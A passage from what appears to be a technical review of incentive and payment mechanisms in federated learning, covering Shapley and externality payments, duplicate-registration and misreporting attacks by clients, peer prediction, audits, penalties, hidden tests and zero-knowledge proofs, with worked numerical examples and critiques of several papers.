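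In tests on images, handwriting and Twitter posts, the two-phase algorithm produced about the same welfare as federated averaging with full contributions, and usually more than the version in which clients chose their amounts without transfers. The similarity to federated averaging is expected, because the second phase is essentially federated averaging on all the data. The simulated clients followed the rule the theory assumes, with t set at 2 and costs between 0 and 1, so the tests don't show how real organisations would respond to the payments.

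### Charging clients for the data they benefit from

Alkarmi and colleagues count both the clients' benefits and their costs in welfare. Under the externality mechanism, client i receives

$$p_i = c_i s_i - g_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of useful data available to it, including its own, and $g_i$ is what one more useful unit would be worth to it. The first term reimburses the client's costs, as in pay-what-you-contribute, and the second charges it for the data it uses. In equilibrium, these charges pay for the reimbursements.

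The Shapley mechanism instead gives each client its Shapley value, which is the client's contribution to total benefit, averaged over the groups of clients it could join. This leads clients to contribute too much data. Another sample adds the most to a group with little data, and the average includes many small groups. A client therefore earns more for another sample than the sample adds to the full federation.

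Suppose three identical clients each get a benefit of $1 - 1/(1+S)$ from S units of data, and each unit costs 0.01.

| | Total data | Benefit per client | Clients' joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 27 | 0.900 | 2.43 |
| Free sharing | 9 | 0.900 | 2.61 |
| Externality mechanism | 16.3 | 0.942 | 2.66 |
| Shapley mechanism | 32.5 | 0.970 | 2.59 |

In this example, Shapley payments leave the clients slightly worse off than free sharing with no payments. A server that cares only about the model's quality would still prefer Shapley payments, because they bring in twice as much data as the externality mechanism does.

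The Shapley mechanism can also drive away clients with unusual data. Suppose one client's data are useful only to itself, while two others supply 4.5 units each that are useful to everyone. The first client would have a utility of 0.81 if it trained alone. Under the Shapley mechanism, its utility is at most about 0.27, because the mechanism credits the other clients for the benefit they bring it and their data make its own less valuable. The first client would therefore rather leave, and a server whose target population includes people like that client's patients or customers would lose the client's data.

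Alkarmi and colleagues prove that no client loses by joining under the externality mechanism, provided that nobody's data harm anyone else and every client supplies an amount between zero and its maximum. The mechanism is harder to run than its payment formula makes it look, because each client must propose an amount and a price for every client's data. With 1,000 clients, each would have to send 2,000 numbers. The rules prevent clients from influencing the prices they face, and at least three clients must benefit from each client's data. The proof covers only the equilibrium, and they leave finding a procedure that leads clients to it for future work. In their experiments, they calculated the best amounts directly.

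They also trained models on MNIST with three clients, each holding 400 evenly distributed images. At a low cost per sample, the two mechanisms performed similarly. At ten times that cost, the Shapley mechanism gave slightly higher accuracy but lower welfare, and some clients would have been better off leaving. Their theory rules this out for clients with similar data and equal costs, so measured accuracy probably didn't follow the formula in their model.

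When a client's data harm the others on balance, the externality mechanism charges it enough to make leaving attractive. That is the right outcome if the server's objective is to maximize the clients' joint utility. But a rural hospital's records might slightly worsen the model for 25 city hospitals while making it much better for rural patients outside the federation. The mechanism would charge the rural hospital for the harm to the city hospitals without crediting it for the benefit to those patients.

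## Scoring the quality and honesty of contributions

A server that pays per sample pays as much for a careless sample as for a careful one. It can instead pay for what each client's data do for the model, but then it has to divide the credit for one model among many clients. The usual tool is the Shapley value, a client's average improvement to the model over all joining orders. If $v(C)$ is the score of a model trained by the group C and there are n clients, client i receives

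$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The payments add up to the score of the full model. Clients that would improve every group equally get equal pay, and a client that improves no group gets nothing.

### One client under two names

Suppose two clients hold the same data, and a model trained on those data scores 0.6. Whichever client joins first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each client 0.3. If one client registers twice, the 0.6 is split equally among three participants, and that client collects 0.4. With nine registrations, it would collect 0.54. The server still pays 0.6 in total, so all of the gain comes from the honest client. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the same example with a total of 1, where one duplicate raises a seller's share from a half to two-thirds.

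In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), an honest party held images of the digits 0 and 8, and another party held 2s and 8s. As the second party added copies of itself, its combined Shapley payment rose and the honest party's fell. If the honest party then left, the model would suffer, because nobody else had any 0s. The paper removes the advantage of copying by changing how it measures the value of a group's data.

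Another remedy is to change the weights in the formula. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) finds that the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible group of other clients, resists duplication. It also pays 0.3 to each of the two original clients. After one registers twice, each of the three participants gets 0.15, so the duplicating client still gets 0.3 in total. But the honest client's pay halves, which might be reason enough for a competitor to register twice.

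A federation of ten hospitals can avoid the problem by checking who its members are. An open system usually can't.

### Retraining on the wrong data

To calculate Shapley values, the server needs models trained on many subsets of the data. In federated learning, it has to ask the clients to retrain the models, each time leaving out some of their data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a client can use data other than what the server requested. A client's Shapley value rises when some of the retrained models perform better and falls when others do, so the client gains by improving the first kind and worsening the second.

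They simulated this with three clients whose data they divided into 11 or 12 blocks. In the standard setting, where clients hold different samples with the same features, one misreporting client raised its Shapley value by 139%, which implies that its share of the credit rose from about a third to about 80%. When the features also differed, its value rose by 210%.

The misreporting did not affect the model the clients had just trained, because the valuation came afterwards. It did harm when the server used the values to choose data for the next model. When the server kept only the two blocks with the highest values, accuracy was 83.5% with misreporting and 89.9% without. With eight blocks, the difference was less than one percentage point, since there were few blocks to exclude.

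Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, sets a client's pay using only models trained on all or none of each client's data. The client's pay rises with the performance of every such model that includes its data, so it wants those models to be as good as possible. If the client believes that its true dataset produces the best model, it does best by using that dataset. That belief may be wrong if the client knows something about the test data and could tailor its data to match.

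The simulated client gained nothing by misreporting under Truth-Shapley, but the experimental design guaranteed this result. The client could misreport in only two ways, by using its full dataset when the server had asked for part of it or by spoiling models that counted against it, and Truth-Shapley prevents both. Truth-Shapley doesn't prevent duplicate registrations, because it applies the ordinary Shapley formula to whole clients, so the client that registers twice still receives 0.4.

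### Hiding the test data

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* combines Shapley-type payments with a validation set that the clients never see. It scores data by how much they raise the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the validation data. Unlike accuracy, this score penalises overconfidence. If two models are each right 90% of the time, but one reports 90% confidence and the other 99%, their average log scores are −0.33 and −0.47. A Bayesian model trained on three copies of the same dataset becomes overconfident, so padding a dataset with copies tends to lower its score.

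The paper proves that each client expects to earn most by submitting its true data if the others do the same and everyone agrees on the statistical model. It assumes that no client submits data under several names. In tests with three clients, clients earned more on average by submitting their true data than by withholding half of it, tripling it, or corrupting it in various ways. But when the experimenters added enough noise to the validation set, a client could earn more by withholding data or adding noise to it, because the resulting model was less certain and suited the noisy validation set better.

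Capping payments at 0.06 also weakened the incentive to inflate data contributions, because a client that tripled its dataset received the same maximum payment as an honest one.

The choice of weights involves a trade-off between deterring two kinds of dishonesty, submitting false data and duplicating data. More weight on small groups makes a client's pay depend less on other clients' possibly false data. If the server scores each client's data alone, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do, but two copies of the same dataset earn 0.6 each. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* recommends more weight on medium and large groups to resist duplication, but this makes a client's pay depend more on what others submit.

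All of this requires clients to hand their datasets to a trusted mediator, which federated learning is designed to avoid.

### Peer prediction

A server without test data can compare clients with one another. Peer prediction pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

Paying contributors simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose two hospitals label the same scans, 90% of which are healthy, and a careful reader gets any scan right 90% of the time. Two careful readers agree on 82% of the scans, but two who write "healthy" every time without looking agree on all of them. The server can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the two give the same label to different scans. That rate is 70.5% for the careful readers and 100% for the lazy ones, so the careful readers score 11.5 points and the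 lazy ones score zero.

Even a well-designed scheme usually has dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which human raters ended up using dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed.

### Payment by distance from a reference distribution

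*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* applies peer prediction to trained models. It measures how far client k's mix of labels is from a published reference mix:

$$\delta_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big|p^{(k)}(i) - p^{(c)}(i)\big|$$

Here $p^{(k)}(i)$ is the share of label i in the client's data and $p^{(c)}(i)$ is its share in the reference. If the reference has ten equally common labels, a client with only pictures of shirts has a distance of 0.9, and a client with equal shares of all ten labels has a distance of 0.

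The paper then derives a limit on how much worse client k's model can be than the model of a randomly chosen peer k′. On data from the reference distribution, the difference in loss is at most

$$\Phi\delta_k^2 + \Phi\delta_{k'}^2 + \Upsilon$$

where Φ and Υ depend on the training problem. The server pays client k an amount that rises as this bound falls. With Φ = 300 and Υ = 200, the lowest values in the ranges the paper estimates, the bound is 200 for two balanced clients and 686 for two clients at a distance of 0.9. Each client therefore has a reason to collect the labels it lacks.

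However, the server can't calculate this payment, because it doesn't see the clients' labels. If it asks them for their distances, each client earns the most by reporting zero. The paper also describes the payment as rewarding a small gap between the two models' losses, which the server can measure if it has suitable test data. But the gap can be small when the bound is large. Two clients that have only shirts will produce equally bad models, so their gap will be close to zero and they will look as good as two balanced clients. A balanced client paired with a shirts-only client will show a large gap, and if the server ignores which model is better, both will be paid little. A server with that test data would do better to score each model directly.

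Even if the server knew the distances, clients could reduce them by throwing data away. A client with 910 pictures of shirts and 10 of each of the other nine kinds of clothing has a distance of 0.81. If it discards 900 shirt pictures, its distance falls to zero, but it loses nine-tenths of its data. To counter this, the paper suggests that the server adjust the payment after evaluating the client's distance, but the server still lacks the information to do so.

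The equilibrium theorem covers effort but not honest reporting. It assumes that a client's utility never falls as its effort rises, so full effort is always a best choice. This assumption conflicts with the paper's account of a client that stops partway because more effort would cost more than it earns.

In experiments on four image datasets, models trained on more skewed data were less accurate. The paper also reports, as a sign of equilibrium, that four clients' utilities stayed roughly constant during training. But clients choose their effort once, before training starts, so we would expect stable utilities whether or not they chose well. A better test varied one client's effort while the others kept theirs at the calculated optimum, and that client did best at its own calculated optimum. This confirms the calculation, but the experimenters knew every client's distance, so it doesn't show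 that a server could make the payments.

### Fabricated data

A client paid for volume might invent some of its data. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023) shows that comparing a client's submission with other clients' data can remove the benefit of doing so when all clients want to estimate the same average. Each client pays for its samples and wants an accurate estimate. The mechanism divides the other clients' data into two parts. It compares the client's submission with one part and adds noise to the other before giving it to the client. The further the client's average is from that of the comparison data, the more noise the mechanism adds.

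Suppose individual values have a standard deviation of 1 and the comparison set is very large. The average of 10 real samples estimates the true average with a squared error of 0.1, and the average of 100 real samples with a squared error of 0.01. A client that collects 10 samples and invents 90 more to match them still has an error of 0.1, so it gets ten times as much noise as a client with 100 real samples. The paper proves that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, that every client does at least as well as it would alone, and that the clients' combined cost and error are at most twice the minimum.

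The choice of comparison affects whether a client can improve its score by fabricating data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) compares the whole distribution of a client's data with the others', instead of only the averages. In the paper's experiments, fabrication always worsened a client's result under the paper's own score. For each of three standard tests, at least one method of fabrication improved the result. These tests included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions and uses a different statistic from the paper's score. The experiments included federations of 20 clients with 2,500 sentences each and 100 clients with 500 each, and all the other clients were honest.

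These comparisons suit clients whose data should be similar, because honest but unusual data can look fabricated. The mechanisms also need the data itself, but in federated learning the server receives model updates, which give it much less to compare.

### Redundant data

Peer prediction can overpay for data the server already has. If five clients submit the same data, they agree perfectly, and the server may owe each of them the full reward. *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings) proposes paying each contribution in proportion to its influence, the amount it reduces the model's loss on test data. A duplicate then earns nothing because it doesn't improve the model. In the two-client example, the first client to contribute would get 0.6 and the second would get 0, however many times it registered.

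If the server scores contributions in the order they arrive, the payments add up to the total improvement, which limits what the server spends. But the chapter's formal definition compares the final model with one trained without the contribution. Then two clients with the same data both get nothing, since removing either one's data makes no difference. If two datasets are worth 1 together and nothing separately, removing either loses the full value, so each earns 1 and the server pays 2 for a model worth 1.

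Paying clients for how much their data reduces the loss when it arrives rewards early contributions. If the loss is 1/n after n samples, the 11th sample reduces it by 1/110 and the 101st by 1/10,100, about 92 times less. Richardson and colleagues conclude that clients will contribute as early as possible. A hospital that joins late has the same labelling costs as one that joined early, so it may not find the smaller payment worthwhile. Their conclusion holds when each sample reduces the loss by less than the one before. When two datasets are useful only together, the first to arrive earns nothing, and its owner earns more by waiting.

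Richardson and colleagues prove that a client does best by either contributing honestly or dropping out, provided that the test data are true and clients know nothing in advance about the data distribution or the model. The assumption about the model is hard to reconcile with federated learning, where the server sends every client the current model. If clients also supply the test data, honesty is still an equilibrium. In a symmetrical case, honesty remains the best choice as long as less than half of the test data are false.

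### Charging for disagreement

Competing companies may have a reason to damage a shared model even if nobody pays them. Dorner and colleagues study N clients that all want to estimate the same average. Each wants a small error for itself and large errors for its rivals, and can distort the estimate it sends. A client can correct the shared result for its own distortion, but its rivals can't. Without payments, there is no equilibrium in which every client limits its distortion.

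Their solution charges client i

$$p_i = C\,\|m_i - \bar m\|^2 - \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\|m_j - \bar m\|^2$$

where $m_i$ is the client's message and $\bar m$ is the average of all the messages. Clients that are further from the average than the others pay, the rest receive money, and the total is zero. With ten clients, adding noise with a variance of 1 increases each rival's squared error by 0.01 and the client's own charge by 0.8C. Distortion is therefore unprofitable when C is above 0.0125. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, and clients also prefer joining to working alone unless they care far more about harming rivals than about their own accuracy.

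The server can also discourage dishonest messages without using money, by returning noisier estimates to clients whose messages are further from the average. Honest clients also get some noise because their samples differ by chance, but Dorner and colleagues prove that errors still shrink with the number of clients at the same rate as under full cooperation.

They prove that when a model is trained over many rounds, large enough charges keep a client's added noise arbitrarily low, whatever the other clients do. The proof covers strongly convex losses, fresh data at every step, and clients that fix their noise levels in advance and don't push the model in a particular direction. In tests on handwriting and Twitter posts, they added noise to the updates of a third of the clients and calculated what those clients would earn. With high enough charges, those clients would earn the most by adding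 almost no noise.

Even at the highest charge, 90% of honest clients in the handwriting test paid less than 0.006 on average, while the largest amount of noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. On the Twitter data, the corresponding figures were 0.034 and 0.079. The averages don't show who the other 10% were, and they could be the clients with the most unusual data. The theory gives each client an expected payment of zero only because it assumes nobody knows beforehand whose data will be unusual, but a rural hospital knows before it joins that its data is unusual.

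### Charging for large updates

To stop clients with different data from exaggerating their updates, Chakarov and colleagues charge for the size of an update instead of its distance from the average:

$$p_i = C\Big(\|m_i\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\|m_j\|^2\Big)$$

The payments again add up to zero. Suppose three clients each send an update of 1, and a fourth sends one of the updates below. A negative payment means the fourth client receives money.

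| Fourth client's update | Payment for disagreement | Payment for size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest, typical data) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (honest, unusual data) | 2C | 0 |
| 3 (a true update of 1, tripled) | 2C | 8C |
| 0 (no training at all) | 0.5C | −C |

Under Dorner and colleagues' rule, an honest client with unusual data pays the same penalty as a client that triples its update. Chakarov and colleagues' rule avoids this, but it pays a client for sending nothing. Their model assumes that clients never shrink their updates, so the proof of honesty does not cover free-riding. A server could combine the rule with a minimum standard for updates, but it would then have to protect that standard from gaming too.

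The size rule can still cost honest clients money. A client's gradient is usually large when the current model fits its data badly, so these clients tend to pay those whose data the model fits well. Chakarov and colleagues bound these payments by assuming that clients' gradients are similar in size. For a given level of difference between clients, the maximum total payment per client is inversely proportional to the number of clients.

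They prove that if everyone else is honest, a client's best update is close to its true one, and the client loses little by being honest. The server has to raise C to bring the best update closer to the true one. The proof covers smooth, strongly convex losses and federated learning in which clients send a single gradient per round.

They also tested the rule on neural networks with three large clients, one of which multiplied its gradients by up to three. Without charges, exaggerating helped this client on the handwriting and Shakespeare character-prediction tasks, and slightly on Twitter posts. High enough charges removed the gain in all three cases. The rule also worked with federated averaging and with a server that took the median of the updates. The tests did not include clients that sent smaller updates than their data produced.

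### Gauntlet, a scoring scheme with real payments

Gauntlet, which pays people in tokens to train language models over the internet, runs on the Bittensor blockchain network. In the run that Lidin and colleagues describe, participants trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. In each round, a validator, which acts as the server, measured how five participants' updates changed the loss on a random sample of text.

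These measurements varied so much from round to round that Lidin and colleagues used them only to rank participants against one another. They combined the rankings over time into a rating like those used in competitive games. In simulations, a participant that processed twice the usual amount of text earned a clearly higher rating, and one whose model was three rounds out of date fell behind.

Pay rises with the square of the gap between a participant's final score and the lowest score in the system. If the lowest score is zero and scores are proportional to computing power, ten processors working together would earn ten times as much as the same processors would earn in total if registered separately. This discourages people from splitting their resources, but it wouldn't stop someone from sending one good update under ten names, since each copy would get the full score.

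To deal with copies, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text in every round. An update should reduce the loss more on the text the participant trained on than on other text. If this difference doesn't appear over time, the participant's score falls towards zero. Participants also lose a quarter of this part of their score each time they fail a basic check, for example by sending an update late.

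The server can make this comparison because the training text is public. Participants supply computing power, and the server decides which data they use. A hospital's records are private, so a server couldn't assign them or test an update on them without the hospital's help.

Participants could modify the standard training program they received. During the first half of training, the loss fell faster than in a conventional comparison run, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants processed extra data or adjusted their settings to get quick improvements. The finished model was about as good as the comparison model. Both scored 51.0% on one benchmark, and their scores differed by half a point or less on two others. Gauntlet rewards an immediate fall in loss, so participants may have favoured changes that helped early but didn't last. The two runs used different training algorithms,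 which could explain the pattern equally well.

An early version of the scheme let participants' models drift apart, so the validator couldn't tell whether a poor score reflected a bad update or a different starting point. Lidin and colleagues then required participants to keep their models identical.

A later run produced a model with 72 billion parameters, and its designers made the copying check stricter. According to *Covenant-72B*, a participant now gets a negative score if its update helps more on random text than on its assigned text. At least 70 participants contributed, and each needed at least eight high-end graphics processors. Participation was lower than planned, so the designers lengthened the training schedule. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag,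 a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%.

The number of unused updates in this run may overstate how common cheating was. An average of 7.5 updates went unused per round, but the system never used more than 20 in a round, so that limit alone accounts for at least 4.4 of the 7.5. The designers kept some participants in reserve to quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

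*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor project that replaced its payment rule. Participants used to train separate models under a winner-takes-all reward, so anyone who expected to come second had little reason to take part. Now they train parts of one model together, and validators pay them in proportion to the work they do. A participant who splits a machine between several identities therefore earns the same total, whereas under Gauntlet's squared scores they would earn less. Because each participant's work depends on what others do to the rest of the model, one participant's effect on the loss is also harder to measure, and the amount of work is an easier basis for payment.

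## Audits, hidden tests and penalties

A server that has only an imperfect measure can keep using it and punish the clients it catches gaming it. In the example of the two hospitals, B gets 9 by claiming payment for a batch it never labelled and 7 by labelling one, so a false claim gains it 2. If the server checks each claim with probability p and fines false ones F, honesty pays better when

$$pF > 2.$$

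If the server checks 10% of claims, the fine has to exceed 20, which is more than twice what B can earn from the whole scheme. A hospital that has signed a contract or paid a deposit might have to pay such a fine, but the owner of a phone can stop taking part. If the server can only withhold its payment of 3, it has to check more than two-thirds of all claims.

Checks also make mistakes. If they catch 10% of false claims but also flag 2% of honest ones, lying raises the chance of a fine by only 8 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 25 to deter it. An honest hospital then loses at least 0.5 on average to mistaken fines.

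### Two thresholds for penalties

Kim and colleagues write a client's payoff as

$$U_i = V_i - \alpha D_i$$

where $V_i$ is its payoff before penalties, $D_i$ is its exposure (roughly, how often it can expect the server to detect a violation), and α is the strength of the penalty. They define two thresholds. The first, $\alpha_{min}$, is the lowest strength at which harmful gaming is no longer any client's best choice. The second, $\alpha_{benign}$, is the highest strength at which some group of clients still gains from useful cooperation, such as sharing calibration signals. They present a proof that both thresholds are finite and that the first never exceeds the second. If so, every server could find a penalty that stops gaming and spares at least some cooperation.

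There may be no such penalty. Suppose a client gains 10 from gaming, with an exposure of 0.1, and 1 from cooperating, with an exposure of 1.

| Penalty strength | Net gain from gaming | Net gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | −49 |
| 100 | 0 | −99 |

Here $\alpha_{min}$ is 100 and $\alpha_{benign}$ is 1. The example meets all the proposition's assumptions, provided clients also have an honest option with no exposure. It is also fairly realistic, because audits for collusion look for clients with suspiciously similar results, and two hospitals that share a labelling guide may well have similar results. A hospital that leaves out its rare cases may be much harder to spot.

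The last step of Kim and colleagues' proof is mistaken. They allow for a "possibly empty" range of penalties that deter gaming and preserve cooperation, but then conclude that the thresholds are in the right order anyway. An appendix adds the condition that the server penalises cooperation no more heavily than gaming, but this isn't enough. For example, if gaming gains 10 and cooperation gains 1, each with an exposure of 1, the penalty would have to be above 10 to deter gaming and below 1 to preserve cooperation. The proof needs the gain per unit of exposure to be at least as high for some form of cooperation as for every form of gaming.

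The lower threshold may not be finite either. Suppose a client can inflate its measure by any amount $x$ from 0 to 1, gaining $x$ with an exposure of $x^2$. If the penalty strength is $\alpha$, its payoff is $x - \alpha x^2$, so for any strength above 0.5 it does best with $x = 1/(2\alpha)$. At a strength of 100 it still inflates the measure by 0.005. Stronger penalties reduce the gaming but never end it, although such a small amount might not matter to the server.

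The upper threshold is the penalty level at which the last worthwhile form of cooperation disappears, so a penalty well below it may already have ended all the others.

### A simulation with 30% gaming clients

Kim and colleagues simulated a federation in which 30% of clients game the metric. They report results on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the later rounds.

| | All clients honest | 30% gaming |
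|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.952 | 0.325 |
| Metric | 0.952 | 0.358 |
| Participation | 0.952 | 0.638 |

The price of gaming, the share of welfare lost, is 0.658. The metric fell by 62%, which any operator would notice, yet the paper describes the result as a low-welfare, high-metric equilibrium in which the metric and participation "still look healthy". A Goodhart distortion requires the measure to rise or hold steady. The paper's Fashion-MNIST experiment is a much better example, because the public score rose while tail accuracy fell.

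Participation also fell by a third. With honest clients, welfare and participation are identical to three decimal places, which suggests that the simulator links them closely. If welfare falls in proportion to participation, client departures account for about half of the loss.

In the simulation, raising the penalty strength fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5, lowered the price of gaming only from 0.668 to 0.643. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the penalty approaching $\alpha_{min}$ while staying below $\alpha_{benign}$. But the simulation can't locate either threshold. It fixes the share of gaming clients at 30%, so no penalty can make a gaming client honest, and it includes no cooperating groups that a penalty could discourage.

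They also varied how much of the metric came from a public test, with the rest coming from hidden or randomised tests.

| Weight of public test | Metric minus welfare | Welfare | Participation | Price of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.058 | 0.341 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.325 | 0.638 | 0.658 |
| 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.309 | 0.603 | 0.675 |

The gap between metric and welfare shrank by four-fifths, almost entirely because the public test carried less weight. The gap divided by that weight is about 0.055 in every run, so clients were apparently inflating the public score as much as before. Welfare fell, perhaps because clients saw less reward for genuine contributions, as Kim and colleagues suggest. An operator who judged the change by the gap would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

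### What hidden tests can guarantee

Kim and colleagues also argue for hidden tests mathematically. They write the metric as

$$M = \rho M_{pub} + (1-\rho) M_{priv}$$

and state that lowering ρ, the weight of the public test, never raises the manipulability index. Their proof assumes that clients can change the hidden score only by changing welfare. In other words, it assumes that nobody can game the hidden test. It is then hardly surprising that giving the hidden test more weight leaves less room for gaming. The difficult part is building a test for which the assumption is true.

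Even with the assumption, the statement is false for the index as defined. Suppose nobody can game either test, but one client could improve the model enough to raise welfare and the hidden score by 0.2 and the public score by 0.05. With ε = 0.001, the index is about 0.25 if only the public test counts and almost 1 if only the hidden test counts. The proof misses this case because it covers only changes that leave welfare the same.

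A secret test can still measure the wrong thing, for instance if it contains only city patients. It can also become less secret if clients see their scores after every round, because a client can try one change after another and keep those that raise its score. Kim and colleagues suggest releasing scores in broad bands or after a delay, which would slow this down but also give honest clients less guidance.

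Another option is to choose the test after the client has finished training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for audits of language models. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. A server that receives clients' updates directly can get the same protection by drawing new test cases after the deadline. Both methods need new test material each time, which may be scarce for a rare disease.

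### Auditing some of the clients

Clients hold plenty of test cases, but a server may be able to inspect only a few clients. Kim and colleagues tested how well such partial audits estimate the damage from gaming. They ran federated training with six patterns of gaming and measured the shared model's accuracy on every client's held-out tail images. They then compared the resulting price of gaming with estimates from random samples of clients.

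| Share of clients audited | Rank correlation with true damage | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.771 | 0.022 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.771 | 0.006 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the audits put the six patterns in exactly the right order of damage. Auditing half of the clients gave a lower correlation (0.771) than auditing a quarter (0.943), which seems odd, but the difference is too small to justify preferring 25%. With only six patterns, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.943, and swapping the first and third gives 0.771.

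The standard deviation is a better guide, and falls steadily as coverage rises. In a federation of 30 clients, an audit of 10% covers three clients and has a standard deviation of 0.022, more than half the price of gaming of 0.04 in the main Fashion-MNIST experiment. Kim and colleagues also checked which patterns would trigger an alarm at a price of gaming of 0.05. At every level of coverage, the audits raised one false alarm among the six patterns and missed none of the harmful ones.

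A real server would find this harder, because the estimates rely on a comparison run with only honest clients. The audits also measure how well the shared model works for the audited clients, so they can show that gaming has done damage but not who did it. A server therefore can't use them to decide whom to fine.

Kim and colleagues propose a greedy rule for choosing which individual clients to audit. The server repeatedly picks the client whose audit would most reduce gaming, given the clients already picked, until the budget runs out. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction if audits have diminishing returns, meaning that auditing one client never makes auditing another more valuable. Copying violates this condition, because the server may have to inspect two clients to discover that their data match. The server also has to know in advance how much each audit would reduce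 gaming. If clients can work out who will be audited, the audits won't deter the others, so the server should make some of its checks at random.

### Noise added for privacy

The noise that clients add to their updates for privacy can also hide gaming. If the noise halves the chance of detection, the server has to double the penalty to deter the same behaviour.

Kim and colleagues tested noise in the Fashion-MNIST setting. They limited the size of each client's update and added random noise at three levels.

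| Noise level | Tail accuracy, all honest | Tail accuracy, 30% gaming | Reported price of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.883 | 0.829 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.844 | 0.781 | 0.110 |

The reported price doubles at the highest noise level, but mainly because of the benchmark. Each price compares a gaming run with honest training without noise, so it includes the damage that noise does to honest training, which is 3.9 percentage points at the highest level. Comparing runs with the same amount of noise gives prices of 0.061, 0.058 and 0.075. (The first of these differs from the reported 0.055 because the reported prices imply a benchmark accuracy of 0.877, not the 0.883 in the table.)

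The accuracy lost to gaming rises by 0.9 points between no noise and the highest noise level. That is less than the unexplained 1.2-point difference between honest runs in the experiment that added tail classes to the public score. The noise experiment also included no penalties or attempts to detect gaming, so it doesn't test whether noise makes gaming harder to catch.

### How penalties can empty a federation

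Mistaken penalties make joining less attractive to honest clients, and each client that leaves may make the model less useful to the rest. Kim and colleagues describe this process with a participation map,

$$x_{t+1} = F_\Theta(\Delta U(x_t))$$

where $x_t$ is the share of clients taking part in round t and ΔU is what a client gains by joining when that share took part in the previous round. $F_\Theta(u)$ is the share of clients whose private threshold for joining is no higher than u.

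Suppose the model is worth x to each client when a share x takes part, the thresholds range evenly from 0.2 to 0.7, and an honest client expects to lose s to mistaken penalties. The map is then

$$x_{t+1} = 2(x_t - s - 0.2)$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. Without penalties, the tipping point is 40%. Above it, participation climbs to 100%, and below it, participation falls to zero.

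A full federation stays full if s rises to 0.3, but if s rises to 0.35, participation falls from 100% to 90%, 70%, 30% and then zero. The operator would get no warning, because every smaller increase in penalties leaves participation unchanged.

Penalties too small to drive any clients out still make the federation more fragile. At s = 0.1, the tipping point rises from 40% to 60%. If a network failure removes half of the clients for one round, the federation recovers without penalties but collapses with them.

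Kim and colleagues measure resilience as 1 minus the steepest slope of the map. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, there is no tipping point and participation always settles at the same level, but that level could be very low. For example, if nobody ever joins, the slope is zero and resilience is 1, the highest possible score.

They also propose that the server switch automatically to a safer policy when participation approaches the tipping point. One example they give is stronger auditing, which could raise s and cause even more clients to leave. Suspending penalties until clients return might be a better emergency measure, although gaming would go unpunished in the meantime.

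It is unclear how likely such a collapse is. In the simulations, participation stayed at about 63% or 64% at every penalty strength. In the model, joining is equally worthwhile for every client, but in practice clients with unusual data probably face the most mistaken penalties. A small fall in participation could therefore mean losing most of the rural hospitals.

### Proving what a client did

If false reports were easier to detect, the server could use smaller penalties. Several recent systems try to make detection easier with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its data to the server without revealing the data. One reason for the interest is that European Union rules on training data and record-keeping for high-risk AI systems take effect in December 2027, and in August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

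*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) has each client commit to its dataset, then prove that its sample count matches the dataset and that its model's loss on those data is below an agreed limit. A hospital could no longer claim 600 samples without producing 600 records of some kind.

In a benchmark on handwritten digits, a client took about 80 seconds to produce a proof and the server took less than a second to check it. Proofs for more complicated rules took up to 640 seconds. The machine had 32 virtual processors, and each proof covered at most four small images. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, even the simplest proof would take more than three hours each round for 600 images.

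George and colleagues also tested the loss limit without generating proofs. They trained a model with 100 clients for 100 rounds, and in two of those rounds a fifth of the clients sent a model that always answers "0". Final accuracy was 49.4% when the server enforced the limit and 33.1% when it didn't.

Those clients were saboteurs, but a client gaming the scheme would probably pass. Easy scans produce a low loss, so a hospital can stay under the limit by leaving out its hardest cases, while an honest hospital that includes them may fail. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) uses a similar proof that reveals to the server only whether a client's loss is below a threshold, which makes it even harder to notice that a client's data are suspiciously easy.

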